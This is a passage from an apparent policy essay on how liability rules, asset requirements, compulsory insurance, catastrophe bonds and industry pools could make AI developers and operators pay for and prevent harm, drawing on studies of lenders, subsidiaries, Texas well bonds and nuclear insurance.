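In their own model, published in full in 1997, the effect of full liability depends on what the lender can see. If the lender can see both the firm's precautions and its profits, full liability leads to the right amount of care and the right amount of lending. In the running example, such a lender would make $4.6 million of care a condition of the loan. If the firm can hide its profits, full liability makes lenders turn away some worthwhile projects, and partial liability does better. If the firm can hide its precautions, then even under full liability the lender may offer terms that reward care less often than society would want. To use these results, a regulator would have to know whether a firm could hide its profits or its precautions.

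In 1996 Congress exempted lenders from Superfund liability unless they took part in their borrowers' day-to-day management. *Fresh Start or Fresh Water* (Bellon 2021) compares factories in the region where *Fleet Factors* had applied with factories elsewhere. After the change, on-site pollution at the first group rose by 13.7 per cent relative to the others, although Pitchford's reasoning implies that cheaper loans should have given them more reason and more money to prevent it. The increase was larger at firms close to bankruptcy, and air pollution that Superfund did not cover stayed the same. The 2026 version estimates that borrowers cut their investment in pollution control by 14.7 per cent.

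The most likely explanation is that lenders could see more than Pitchford assumed and had been using their influence. Pitchford (2001), replying to critics, agreed that the perverse effect is weaker when creditors have bargaining power. A bank can send an engineer to inspect a storage tank, but it would find an AI developer's safety research much harder to judge.

### Parent companies and contractors

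The best evidence on parent companies is that subsidiaries polluted more after *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Superfund case in which the Supreme Court gave some parents more protection. Before it, some regional appeals courts made a parent pay for an insolvent subsidiary's clean-up if the parent controlled the subsidiary, and others if it merely had the power to. Still others required proof that the owners had abused the corporate form, for example through fraud. The Supreme Court rejected the two broader tests. A parent now pays as an operator only if it ran the polluting site itself, which does not include normal supervision such as appointing directors and approving budgets.

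Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used this as a natural experiment. They compared plants in regions that lost a broad test with plants in regions that had always used the narrow one, from 1994 to 2003. Their data covered 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 plants each. They made the comparison among plants with the same parent and among plants that used the same chemicals, so a parent's general decline or a change in demand for a chemical should not explain the result. Over the five years after the ruling, plants in regions that lost the broad test released 5 to 9 per cent more toxic waste into the ground than the others. The working paper's cover sheet gives 5.9 per cent, which looks like a misprint, since the paper's text and the published version (Akey and Appel, 2021) both give the range.

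Pollution-reducing changes to production processes became 15 to 17 per cent less common, mostly in the less solvent subsidiaries. Investors seem to have understood this, since shares in the most exposed parents rose by about 1 per cent around the Supreme Court hearing. Plants report their own emissions, and the Environmental Protection Agency may have pursued weak subsidiaries less eagerly after the ruling, so part of the effect could come from looser enforcement. But other federal waste rules applied to working plants throughout, and liability evidently influenced the plants' behaviour in addition to those rules.

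An increase of 5 to 9 per cent is modest, partly because the ruling changed only one way of reaching the parent's money. Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries* reports a far larger figure for the chemical industry, where each extra layer of companies in a corporate group was associated with 39 per cent higher toxic emissions. This is a correlation, and groups with dirtier plants may have had more reason to add layers.

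*Optimal Structure of Penalties with Judgment-Proof Injurers* (Pommey 2026) shows that how a regulator divides a penalty between a company and its contractor matters if the contractor may be unable to pay. Economists had long held that the division makes no difference, because the two can shift the penalty between them by contract. Suppose a rich developer hires a contractor with $50 million, and a regulator splits a $1,000 million penalty equally between them. The contractor can pay only $50 million of its half, so the two together lose $550 million. If their care depends on their joint loss as in the running example, they spend $4.0 million on it, compared with $4.6 million if the regulator charges the developer alone. But charging only the hiring company can lead to too much care if the contractor has most of the bargaining power. The paper also finds that when two partners might both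 be insolvent, an equal split works best if they are equally rich, and a larger share for the richer one works best if they are not.

These results suggest seeking compensation from the companies that funded or profited from the AI system, and not only from the firm that ran it, as the families did when they sued both Google and Character.AI.

### Managers' money and liberty

A manager can escape both the company's bankruptcy and the accident itself by leaving in time. In the earlier example, cutting care from $4.6 million to $1.6 million added $3 million to profit and raised the chance of an accident by 1.9 percentage points. A manager with a bonus of 2 per cent of profit would gain $60,000 from the cut. If an accident would also take the manager's own $5 million fortune, even after the manager had left the company, the cut would cost the manager $95,000 on average, more than the bonus.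 A manager with $3 million would still cut care. Companies usually promise to cover their managers' legal bills and buy insurance for them, which removes much of the incentive to take care.

Prison deters people who have no money to lose, and nobody can insure against it, but the threat has to reach individuals. PG&E pleaded guilty in 2020 to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter over a wildfire. It paid a fine of about $3.5 million, a tiny fraction of what it paid to settle the fire claims, and no executive went to prison. Prosecutors must also prove beyond reasonable doubt that a particular person behaved badly, which is difficult when many people each made a small decision about safety. Managers who faced prison for an accident but got only a bonus for success might also turn down projects that were good for society.

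In its lawsuit against OpenAI, the Florida Attorney General's Office seeks to hold the company's CEO, Sam Altman, personally liable for what it calls "reckless and willful conduct". ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* reports ten counts, including negligence, strict liability and public nuisance. The state also opened a criminal investigation of the company in April 2026, accusing it of facilitating a mass shooting at Florida State University. These are allegations, and it will be hard to prove that a chatbot caused a shooting.

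### Strict liability or negligence for AI

Weil would combine his punitive damages with strict liability, because he thinks the law should treat training the most advanced AI systems as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting. He expects courts applying negligence to ask whether a developer ran the usual safety tests, not whether it should have released the system at all. If the usual tests are inadequate, a developer can meet that standard and still release a dangerous system.

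When operators are moderately short of assets, negligence still works better than strict liability, but only if the courts set the right standard. If the courts in the running example accept an industry custom of spending $2 million on care, an operator with $400 million in assets spends only that much, and the chance of an accident is 1.35 per cent, compared with 0.25 per cent under strict liability. Customs in AI safety are new and change quickly, which favours strict liability for companies that can pay.

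Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung argue that lawsuits should mainly fill gaps until regulation arrives. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, disagrees, because liability charges developers directly for the risks they create. But he accepts that liability does little to encourage safety research that benefits everyone, or to address harm that results from a long chain of causes. If warning incidents turn out to be rare, he would consider requiring official approval of AI systems, as for medicines. The two positions are therefore closer than the papers' titles suggest. For disasters too large for any firm to pay for, they differ mostly on how common warning incidents are.

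Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, opposes strict liability for a different reason: most victims already have insurance of their own, such as health insurance. He argues that strict liability makes companies insure the same injuries again, and the public pays for the second policy through higher prices. Geistfeld, who works on the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI, is responding to a common argument for strict liability, that victims often cannot prove negligence because nobody can see how an AI system reached its decision.

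An invented example shows how this can hurt the people the rule should protect. Suppose AI products cause each customer an average of $10 of injuries a year, and health insurance covers them for $11.50, including 15 per cent for overheads. Strict liability cuts the injuries to $8, so health cover now costs $9.20. But the firms' liability insurance adds $12 to prices, $8 for claims and $4 for lawyers and administration. Only the $8 goes back to the victims or their health insurers, so the customer's net cost rises to $13.20, although the products are safer. On these figures, strict liability is worthwhile only if it cuts injuries by about 30 per cent or more.

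The argument is strongest for frequent, moderate injuries to customers who have good insurance. It is weaker for strangers without health insurance, or for damage that ordinary policies exclude. It has little bearing on catastrophes, where the operator's insurance would cover only a fraction of the claims and the main question is whether liability prevents the accident.

### American law in late 2026

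The US administration wants to rely mainly on liability. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, argue that existing liability law would be more effective than new rules, Eastland reported in October. President Trump added that the Justice Department should step in if models get out of hand. Legal experts told Eastland that existing laws on cybersecurity and product liability may be too weak for the federal government to use. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, said it was unsettled whether companies had any legal duty to secure their models against contributing to harm.

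The administration has also tried to narrow that liability. A White House framework advises states not to make developers pay when someone else uses their models to break the law, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*. Fraudsters and hackers who misuse a model seldom have much money, and victims may never identify them. If the developer is exempt, there is often nobody who can pay.

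In 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed a bill to protect developers from some civil lawsuits. She argued that "outdated liability rules discourage innovation" even when trained professionals use the tools, NBC News reported. Developer immunity does less damage when the users are professionals who remain liable themselves. A liable doctor or lawyer has reason to pay more for a safer tool, if they can tell which tool is safer and can pay for the harm their own mistakes cause.

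Congress has been slow to act, and Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes lawsuits under existing law as one of the main routes to compensation for now. Some have made progress. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, one of several cases that families later settled. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* (2026) treats the ruling as a turning point for claims about the design of AI systems, and notes that the president's order against state AI regulation does not stop the courts.

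California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face break-in, relying on the old law of public nuisance. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the company knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards, according to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the risky practices. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards. Bonta's office argues in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from the company's unsafe experiments.

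Neither remedy is tied to the damage Hugging Face suffered. An order to change practices works like a minimum safety level for one company, and it works even if the company could not pay for a disaster. Taking away profits is weaker because it cancels only what the company gained by skimping on safety, so a company that expects to keep those gains half the time still expects to profit.

### European product liability

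The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and makes the manufacturer liable for harm from a defect even if no one was negligent. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or its causal role where technical complexity makes proof too difficult. A company that substantially modifies a product takes on a manufacturer's liability. The old directive let countries cap a producer's total liability for identical products. The new one doesn't, so a company that can pay more than the old cap is no longer protected by it.

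Under the directive, people can claim for injury, including psychological injury, and for loss of private property or data, even if they never bought the product, but companies such as Hugging Face cannot claim. In most countries, manufacturers can defend themselves by showing that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. That defence could be important for AI systems whose behaviour surprises their own makers.

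Businesses must rely instead on each country's own law, which often requires proof of fault. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have made fault easier to prove, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. When a manufacturer is insolvent or no longer exists, the Product Liability Directive allows but does not require member states to compensate victims through special schemes, preferably without public money.

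## Asset requirements, bonds and compulsory insurance

A government can reduce the need for such compensation schemes through financial responsibility requirements, which make operators hold a set amount of assets, bonds or insurance before they may operate. Most drivers and many firms that transport hazardous waste must meet one. These rules probably exist mainly to get victims paid. Shavell doubts that this is the best reason for them, because lawsuits are an expensive way to deliver money. He cites a 2002 estimate that victims received only 42 per cent of what defendants in American injury cases paid out. He thinks the better reason is that the rules affect who takes up a dangerous activity and how careful they are.

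### Who an asset requirement keeps out

In Shavell's 2005 model, the state can see how much an operator owns but not how careful it is or what it gains from the activity. The state's simplest option is to bar operators whose assets fall below a set amount.

If the law requires $100 million in assets, the operator with $50 million in the running example can no longer run its project worth $5 million. This prevents a net loss to society of $16.6 million. But it also cannot run a project worth $30 million, which would be worthwhile even with the operator's poor care, since care and expected harm total $21.6 million.

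Shavell proves that a minimum asset requirement is worth having if the average gain from the activity is smaller than the expected harm when nobody takes care ($100 million in the running example). He also proves that the best minimum is always below the full harm. For example, an operator with $900 million spends $4.5 million on care. Its activity costs society $5.61 million, including that care, and it expects to bear $5.50 million of this. A minimum equal to the full harm of $1,000 million would stop it from running projects worth between $5.50 million and $5.61 million, saving society at most $0.11 million per project. But it would also stop a project worth $10 million, at a loss to society of $4.4 million.

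Owners can respond to a high minimum by putting more money into the firm, which makes the minimum less harmful, but the extra capital can cost more than it saves. Suppose the figures in the running example are yearly, and owners could earn 3 percentage points more elsewhere than on money held in a safe reserve. Adding $950 million to the reserve of the operator with $50 million would cost its owners $28.5 million a year, while the resulting better care would save society $16 million a year.

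### What compulsory cover changes

An insurer can put up the same money far more cheaply, because it does not have to set aside the full amount for every client. In Shavell's example, a person with assets of $100,000 has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1,000,000 of harm. Without insurance, this person pays $1,000 on average. A rule that requires $500,000 of cover raises this to a premium of $5,000, so an activity worth $3,000 to the person is no longer worthwhile. If the insurer adjusts the premium to the risk, the rule also gives the person more reason to take care, because cutting the risk by a tenth of a percentage point saves $500 instead of the $100 it would save without insurance.

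The person would never buy this cover voluntarily, because most of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victim. But requiring full cover can stop worthwhile activities. Someone who would gain more than the expected harm of $10,000 but owns less than $10,000 cannot pay the premium. For individuals, the best requirement may therefore again be below the full harm. Firms can usually borrow against what they expect to earn, so Shavell thinks full cover is right for them if their insurers can observe how much care they take. He makes an exception for firms that endanger only their own customers, because well-informed buyers already give them a reason to take care.

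### What the insurer can see

Suppose the law makes the $50 million operator in the running example insure the whole $1,000 million. If the insurer can check the operator's precautions, the premium is $1,000 million times the accident probability, so the operator minimises the full social cost, which is spending on care plus expected harm. It spends $4.6 million on care and $1 million on the premium, and it turns down any project worth less than the combined $5.6 million, as it should.

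Insurance of this kind also counters short-sightedness because, as Trout points out, premiums bring the cost of future accidents into the present. A manager who cut spending on care from $4.6 million to $1.6 million would save $3 million this year, but the premium would rise from $1 million to $20 million.

If the insurer cannot see what the operator does, however, an operator with full cover loses nothing in an accident, so it spends nothing on care. This weaker motive to avoid a loss that someone else will pay for is called moral hazard. The insurer expects it and charges $100 million, which the operator cannot pay, so the operator has to close. Insuring only the harm above the operator's own $50 million does not solve the problem, because any premium high enough to cover the insurer's losses would leave the operator with too little of that money to have a reason to be careful.

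A lower requirement keeps the operator in business but makes it more dangerous. If its own money and insurance cover must total $500 million, the premium is about $12 million. That leaves the operator with less than $38 million to lose, so it takes less care. Lender liability had the same effect because a charge paid in advance left the owner with less at stake. The table compares the cases in millions of dollars.

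| Rule for the operator with $50 million | Care | Accident probability | Care plus expected harm | Operator's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No requirement | 1.6 | 2% | 21.6 | 2.6 |
| Full cover, insurer sees care | 4.6 | 0.1% | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Cover up to 500, insurer cannot see care | 1.3 | 2.6% | 27.8 | 14.6 |
| Full cover, insurer cannot see care | cannot operate | – | – | – |

With cover up to $500 million, the operator is less careful but gives up every project worth less than $14.6 million, most of which would leave society worse off. Whether compulsory insurance is better than a plain asset requirement depends on which effect is larger, and Shavell gives an example of each case.

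In one example, the harm is 100 and its probability is 10 per cent whatever anybody does. A third of people gain 15 from the activity and should engage in it, and the rest gain 5 and should not. Requiring assets of 50 deters the people who gain 5, but also shuts out everybody with less than 50. Compulsory full insurance costs 10, so it deters the same people but admits anyone who owns at least 10. In the other example, care costs 2.49 and lowers the accident probability from 15 to 10 per cent. A person with 50 at stake takes care because it reduces their expected loss by 2.50. After paying a premium of 4, the same person has 46 at stake and stops taking care, because it would reduce their expected loss by only 2.30.

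### Texas oil and gas wells

In June 2001 Texas passed a law requiring every oil and gas operator to back its environmental obligations with a bond from an insurer or bank, or with similar private cover. A bond suits a cost like plugging a well, which is certain to come due and easy to check. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used the law to measure how much the possibility of escaping these obligations through bankruptcy had shaped the industry.

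Boomhower's *Online Appendix* reports that four-fifths of the 8,235 operators producing before the rule had revenue of about $1 million a year or less, and a fifth had less than $27,000. The rule took effect in March 2002, and each firm had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence. The state had assigned the renewal months and firms could not change them, so for a year Boomhower could compare firms that already had a bond with similar firms that did not need one yet. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) explains that insurers based their premiums on a driller's safety record and its ability to pay for environmental damage.

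About 16 per cent of operators left the industry in the rule's first year, compared with the 10 per cent Boomhower would have expected without it. Among the smallest fifth of operators, 28 per cent left, up from 17 per cent the year before, while the rate among the largest fifth stayed at 7 per cent. The smallest four-fifths of firms also produced about 5 per cent less once they had a bond. Renewing a licence had no measurable effect on output in the years before and after, so the renewal itself did not cause the drop.

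Among the smallest three-fifths of firms, 15.6 per cent of leases passed to other operators in the first year, compared with 9 per cent in neighbouring years. For these firms' better leases, the figures were 12.8 and 3.9 per cent. Most of the production went to larger firms with better environmental records. Some high-cost production stopped, and Boomhower thinks that production may have cost society more than it was worth.

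The environmental record improved. The number of unplugged wells abandoned by firms leaving the industry fell from about 16 a month to about 3. Violations of water protection rules per lease fell by about 23 per cent. Blowouts (uncontrolled escapes of oil or gas from a well) fell by 69 per cent relative to the number of active drilling rigs.

The figures for abandoned wells and for exit are the most convincing, because they changed when the bonds became compulsory. The evidence on violations and blowouts is weaker. Boomhower measures both from June 2001, nine months before any firm needed a bond. Drillers may have cleaned up early to qualify for lower premiums, but something else could have changed then. Boomhower checked the state's other oil and gas rules from 2001 and 2002 and found them mostly procedural. A comparison with neighbouring Louisiana puts the fall in blowouts at 51 per cent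 instead of 69. The blowout records cannot be matched reliably to individual firms, so they do not show that small firms were responsible for the improvement.

The study also cannot fully separate firms that became more careful from careless firms that left. Both changes are good for the neighbours, but only the first shows that insurance improves care. Texas was also an easy case for insurers, because they could look up a driller's past violations and the typical bill was the small cost of plugging a well. The size of the bond matters too, since the tiny bonds on federal land gave operators little reason to plug their wells.

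### When insurers make their clients safer

Lawyers use the term "regulation by insurance" for the idea that insurers can do a regulator's job. Insurers can make a client bear the first part of any loss, charge more for riskier conduct, inspect the client's operations, or refuse cover. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers US nuclear plants, employs nuclear engineers to inspect them and uses the results to set premiums. Trout cites a study in which American drivers who let their insurer monitor them became 30 per cent safer, although they were already safer than other drivers.

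Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only if firms were already careless for some other reason, such as thin assets or competition, and if the insurer's efforts to reduce risk outweigh the moral hazard that insurance creates. Insurers try hardest when they could lose a lot on one client. People in the industry told him that policies above about $100 million get far more attention than smaller ones. Studies of pollution insurance fit this pattern. Cover for large accidents, such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks, seems to have reduced them, while cover for small, frequent pollution has had little benefit and has sometimes made it worse.

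The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz are more sceptical. One of their objections, which Trout accepts, is that an insurer that pays to make a client safer may not profit from it, because a rival can then offer the client a lower premium. Another problem is that a liability insurer loses money when its client has to pay damages, not whenever the client does harm, so it has reason to hire lawyers if winning lawsuits costs less than preventing accidents.

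Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found this in cyber insurance, which covers the costs of hacking and data breaches. According to Trout, they found that insurers hired lawyers who buried damaging information. This lowered the clients' liability but left other people at greater risk, since nobody could learn from the breach. CSIS, a Washington think tank, reports in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) that the cyber market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a reliable way to verify clients' security. A post published by the Institute for Law & AI, whose author works for the same AI insurance start-up as Trout, leaves open whether AI insurers will spread good practice or merely shield their clients.

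Trout thinks strict liability would help. Under negligence, a client can escape payment by hiding evidence of its carelessness, whereas under strict liability that evidence hardly matters. But strict liability does not solve the problem of harm that takes decades to appear. By the time asbestos claims arrived, the policies were decades old and some of the firms had closed, so it was too late for higher premiums to make the firms more careful.

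Trout expects insurers to do best when accidents mostly injure strangers and the main clients are a few large companies, as would be the case with AI disasters. But AI changes quickly, there is no record of past AI disasters, and criminals may cause some of the harm. Trout finds that insurers price rare dangers fairly well once they have thought of them, but badly before that. The attacks of September 2001 and the business closures of the pandemic both caught them unprepared.

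He therefore recommends a narrow rule requiring a few leading developers to insure explicitly against catastrophes, preferably with one specialised insurer. Developers could not meet the requirement through an insurance company they own. He warns against making thousands of firms buy policies of around $100 million for every kind of AI accident, because insurers would compete to sign up clients cheaply, fill the policies with exclusions, and wait to see what went wrong.

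The judgment-proof argument, by contrast, applies to the small firms that use other companies' models. In the running example, an operator with $10 million spends nothing on care. If it had to insure up to $50 million, with an insurer that could see its precautions, it would spend $1.6 million and the accident probability would fall from 10 to 2 per cent. But insurers seldom look closely at policies of that size. Compulsory cover for small firms is likely to work only where insurers can check precautions cheaply, as they could in Texas.

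### Insurers' retreat from AI

Insurers have been trying to cover less AI risk. In April 2026 the news site The Information reported that American state regulators had approved more than 80 per cent of requests from large insurers' subsidiaries to exclude AI-related damage from business policies. According to CSIS, more than 60 insurers filed for such exclusions this year. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley are among those that have sought permission, and another insurer, Mosaic, called the technology too much of a "black box".

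Many policies still do not mention AI, which leaves claims open to dispute (Rosanes, 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*). American courts tend to read unclear wording in the client's favour, so these policies often cover AI anyway. Explicit exclusions remove that benefit. They are spreading through general and professional liability policies, and most clients have not checked their policies for them (Lucas, 2026, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*).

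The effect on victims depends on whom they sue. Wolf River Electric, which installs solar panels, claims that incorrect search results cost it $24 million in sales in 2024 and has sued Google for $110 million. Google can pay with or without insurance. If a ten-person company's AI agent had done the same damage and the company's insurance policy excluded AI, Wolf River would have recovered almost nothing.

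The effect on care is less obvious. A firm with substantial assets may become more careful if it loses its cover, because more of its own money is at risk. Shavell mentions banning liability insurance as a way to make cautious people take more care, and some laws already ban insurance against criminal fines. A firm with almost no assets has little to lose either way, so an exclusion mainly removes an insurer that might have checked on it.

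Some insurers offer cover for AI. In June 2026 the insurer CFC wrote it explicitly into seven of its product lines, and Munich Re insures the performance of an AI mortgage-screening tool that it has evaluated itself. CSIS puts the largest limits for such products at $25 million to $50 million per client, which would be a real improvement for a small firm but is trivial for a developer. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover in all. According to the economics website EconoFact, some AI companies are considering setting aside investors' money to pay claims themselves. That money would still belong to the company, so setting it aside would not increase what the owners could lose.

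Insurers have reasons for caution besides the lack of data. CSIS cites a 2025 assessment by the Geneva Association, an insurance industry body, that judged generative AI against nine standard tests of whether a risk is insurable. Generative AI failed three, because the largest possible loss is too big, nobody knows how often losses will happen, and clients know far more than insurers about how they use AI. Many businesses also depend on the same few models, so one failure could produce thousands of claims at once. Insurance copes badly with simultaneous claims because it works by pooling losses that happen at different times.

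These problems limit what compulsory insurance could achieve for developers. Commercial cover runs out at $20 billion, less than a sixth of the damage done by Hurricane Katrina. For catastrophic AI risks, Trout expects insurers to refuse cover, add many exclusions, or charge more than 10 per cent of the policy limit, whereas cyber policies typically cost 0.05 to 0.5 per cent. In the running example, an operator that takes no care pays 10 per cent.

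At that rate, $20 billion of cover would cost $2 billion a year. That is about 3 per cent of Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue and more than 60 times Mistral's annualised sales in mid-2025. A law requiring every developer to buy this cover would put the small ones out of business, and the large ones would pay a premium that might not fall however careful they were. The premium would lead developers to take more care only if the insurer learned to tell safe developers from dangerous ones.

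In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil argues that this has an advantage over having developers hire auditors, because auditors chosen by developers have a conflict of interest, while an insurer risks its own capital on its assessment. The argument is sound for the losses that the insurer covers. But an insurer that would lose at most $20 billion in a $16 trillion disaster has little financial reason to consider the rest of the damage, just as a judgment-proof operator has little reason to consider damage beyond its assets.

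### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers that cannot hold a very large risk sometimes sell it to investors. For hurricanes and earthquakes, they have used catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn a high return but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes similar bonds for AI risks.

A developer would set up a separate legal entity to sell the bonds and hold the proceeds in safe assets. Each year the developer would pay the investors a fee called a coupon. If a defined AI catastrophe occurred, the entity would release some or all of the money to pay for the damage. Because the money is set aside from the start, payment would not depend on the developer surviving the disaster. But the contract would have to require that the money go directly to victims, because if it went to a bankrupt developer, suppliers and other creditors would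 share it.

The definition of a catastrophe is the hardest part to write. The bond could pay when a court awards damages, which is accurate but might take years. It could pay after a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources without permission, which is quick but might not match the harm. Or it could pay once losses across the industry passed a threshold, which avoids arguments about which company was at fault but gives each developer less reason to be careful. The proposal suggests a mixture for the first bonds, in which a technical event would put the money in escrow and a court would later confirm that the developer was liable.

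The proposal assumes that investors would expect to lose 2 per cent of their money a year and would want another four to six times that for taking on such an uncertain risk, giving a coupon of 10 to 14 per cent. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the $50 million would support bonds of roughly $350 million to $500 million. Each developer's coupon would rise or fall with an independent index of its safety practices.

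Even $500 million is only 2.5 per cent of the $20 billion that a company can already insure in principle. The proposal describes the $500 million as a starting point for a market that could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years. The incentive would also be small at first. A developer that halved its coupon by becoming safer would save $5 million a year, whereas leading developers spend hundreds of millions a year on safety research and compliance, according to the proposal. The bonds would have to be many times larger to change developers' behaviour much, and developers would probably issue that much only if a law required it.

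Investors may not want that many bonds. Funds like to hold hurricane bonds alongside shares because hurricanes have little to do with the stock market. But an AI disaster would probably bring down technology shares just as the bonds failed. The proposal suggests that buyers could protect themselves by betting against those shares. It also argues that if the bonds did not sell at a plausible price, this would show that the danger was greater than developers had assumed. Investors could also stay away, however, because they did not know how great the danger was.

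### Pricing disasters that have not happened

Insurers usually estimate risk from past losses, but they have no record of AI disasters to use. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that analysts have not even thought of many of the things that could go wrong. It proposes systematically inventing detailed disaster scenarios and having insurance underwriters estimate their cost.

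Each year the US Treasury publishes a detailed imaginary terrorist attack and asks insurers what they would have to pay. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes copying this exercise. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a cargo plane full of fuel into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. The Treasury gives insurers the coordinates of the crash and assumptions about how soon the cloud service returns. An earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, produced hypothetical losses of more than $240 billion.

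Nearly all insurers above a minimum size have had to take part in the terrorism programme since 2017, and by one estimate more than 700 did so that year. The programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year. Lloyd's of London, an insurance market that has run its own disaster scenarios for decades, had 57 participating firms in 2023. An AI version of the programme would train underwriters, and its scenarios could suggest precautions that companies or governments might take immediately.

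The most serious objection is that an AI disaster could take too many forms, and might set off further disasters, for one scenario a year to be very informative. Carpenter and colleagues reply that much of the damage would be familiar. A power cut costs a hospital the same whether an AI system or a terrorist caused it. They add that terrorism seemed uninsurable in the autumn of 2001, and a market for terrorism insurance now exists, although it depends on the government's promise to share very large losses.

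The exercise estimates the cost of a disaster but not its probability, and an insurer needs both. In the running example, it would show that an accident costs $1,000 million, but not whether an operator's accident probability is 0.1 per cent or 2 per cent. The fair premium is $1 million at the lower probability and $20 million at the higher. The results would be more immediately useful to courts that adopted Weil's punitive damages, since his formula requires the size of a disaster but not its probability.

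## Industry pools and government backstops

Some accidents would cost more than the operator and its insurer could pay. A law can settle in advance who covers the rest. It can make the whole industry share the bill, or it can provide a backstop, which is a stated or implied government promise to cover losses beyond a limit. American law on nuclear accidents has elements of both.

### Nuclear accidents under the Price-Anderson Act

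Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, when private insurers were unwilling to cover a reactor accident on their own. The Act makes the reactor's owner liable for all harm to the public, and the owner must give up most of its legal defences after a severe release of radiation. The table shows where the money would come from, using figures in the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

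| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | Insurers of the site where the accident happened | $500 million |
| Payments after the accident | Owners of all 95 reactors in the pool, equally | Up to $158 million per reactor, or $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners | Up to 5 per cent more, or $0.75 billion |
| Anything above about $16.3 billion | Nobody, unless Congress finds the money | Not set |

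The Act limits owners' payments to $24.7 million a year per reactor, so collecting the full amount would take almost seven years.

No accident has exceeded the first layer of insurance. The most expensive was Three Mile Island in 1979, which cost insurers about $71 million, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Adjusters advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes, and some families returned what they had not spent. The last lawsuit over the accident ended in 2003.

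Defenders of the Act point out that the right to sue is worth little if the defendant runs out of money. The American Nuclear Society, a professional body, argues that without the Act the first claimants could exhaust a company's assets and leave later ones with nothing. It adds that many suppliers would probably have stayed out of the industry without some limit on their liability. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) report in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that the Act has so far earned the government a modest net revenue.

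Critics call the limit a subsidy, because nuclear companies do not pay for insurance against the worst accidents. The meltdowns at Fukushima in 2011 did more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that a similar American accident, with releases from three reactors at one site, would have a liability limit of $47.8 billion. Victims or taxpayers would bear the remaining $42 billion or more. The government's profit so far does not refute the critics, because free insurance benefits a company even if it never has an accident.

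The Act probably does more to compensate victims than to encourage care. In the second layer, the company that caused the accident pays no more per reactor than any other company. If 95 operators equally shared the $1,000 million of harm in the running example, the one that caused the accident would lose only $10.5 million. If it had nothing else at stake, it would spend about $50,000 on care, and the chance of an accident would be 9.5 per cent.

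Real reactor owners have much more at stake, because an accident can destroy the reactor and its future profits. They also face federal safety rules and inspections by their insurers. Together, these pressures probably explain most of the care they take. The fees the government used to charge for its own cover cannot have done much to encourage care. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, notes that each fee was the plant's maximum power output multiplied by a fixed number, so an owner could lower it only by building a smaller plant.

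Sharing the costs of accidents gives reactor owners a reason to watch one another. Reddy, in a newsletter essay on insurance and AI, argues that this is partly why they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants. But they founded it in 1979, when an owner could owe at most $5 million per reactor for another owner's accident, so fear of what another Three Mile Island would do to the whole industry was probably a stronger motive.

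The pool leaves out reactors below 100 megawatts. A plant with six 77-megawatt reactors would need no more than $74 million of insurance, and the government would pay for further harm up to a total of $560 million. The operators likely to be poorest would therefore get the most public cover for each dollar of insurance they buy.

### Making AI developers pay for each other

Under Friedman's proposal for shared residual liability, a developer that causes a catastrophe would normally pay until it had nothing left, and the other leading developers would then cover the rest. He models this on the state guaranty funds that pay claims when an insurer fails.

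Suppose an industry pool has four developers with $1,000 million each and a fifth with $50 million. The fifth causes an accident that does $1,000 million of harm. It pays its $50 million, and the other four split the remaining $950 million, paying $237.5 million each. Victims recover all their losses, instead of the 5 per cent they would recover without the pool.

The weak developer still loses only $50 million in an accident, so it has no new reason to be careful. It spends $1.6 million on care and runs a 2 per cent risk. But each of its rivals now expects to lose $4.75 million through that risk, and may try to reduce it.

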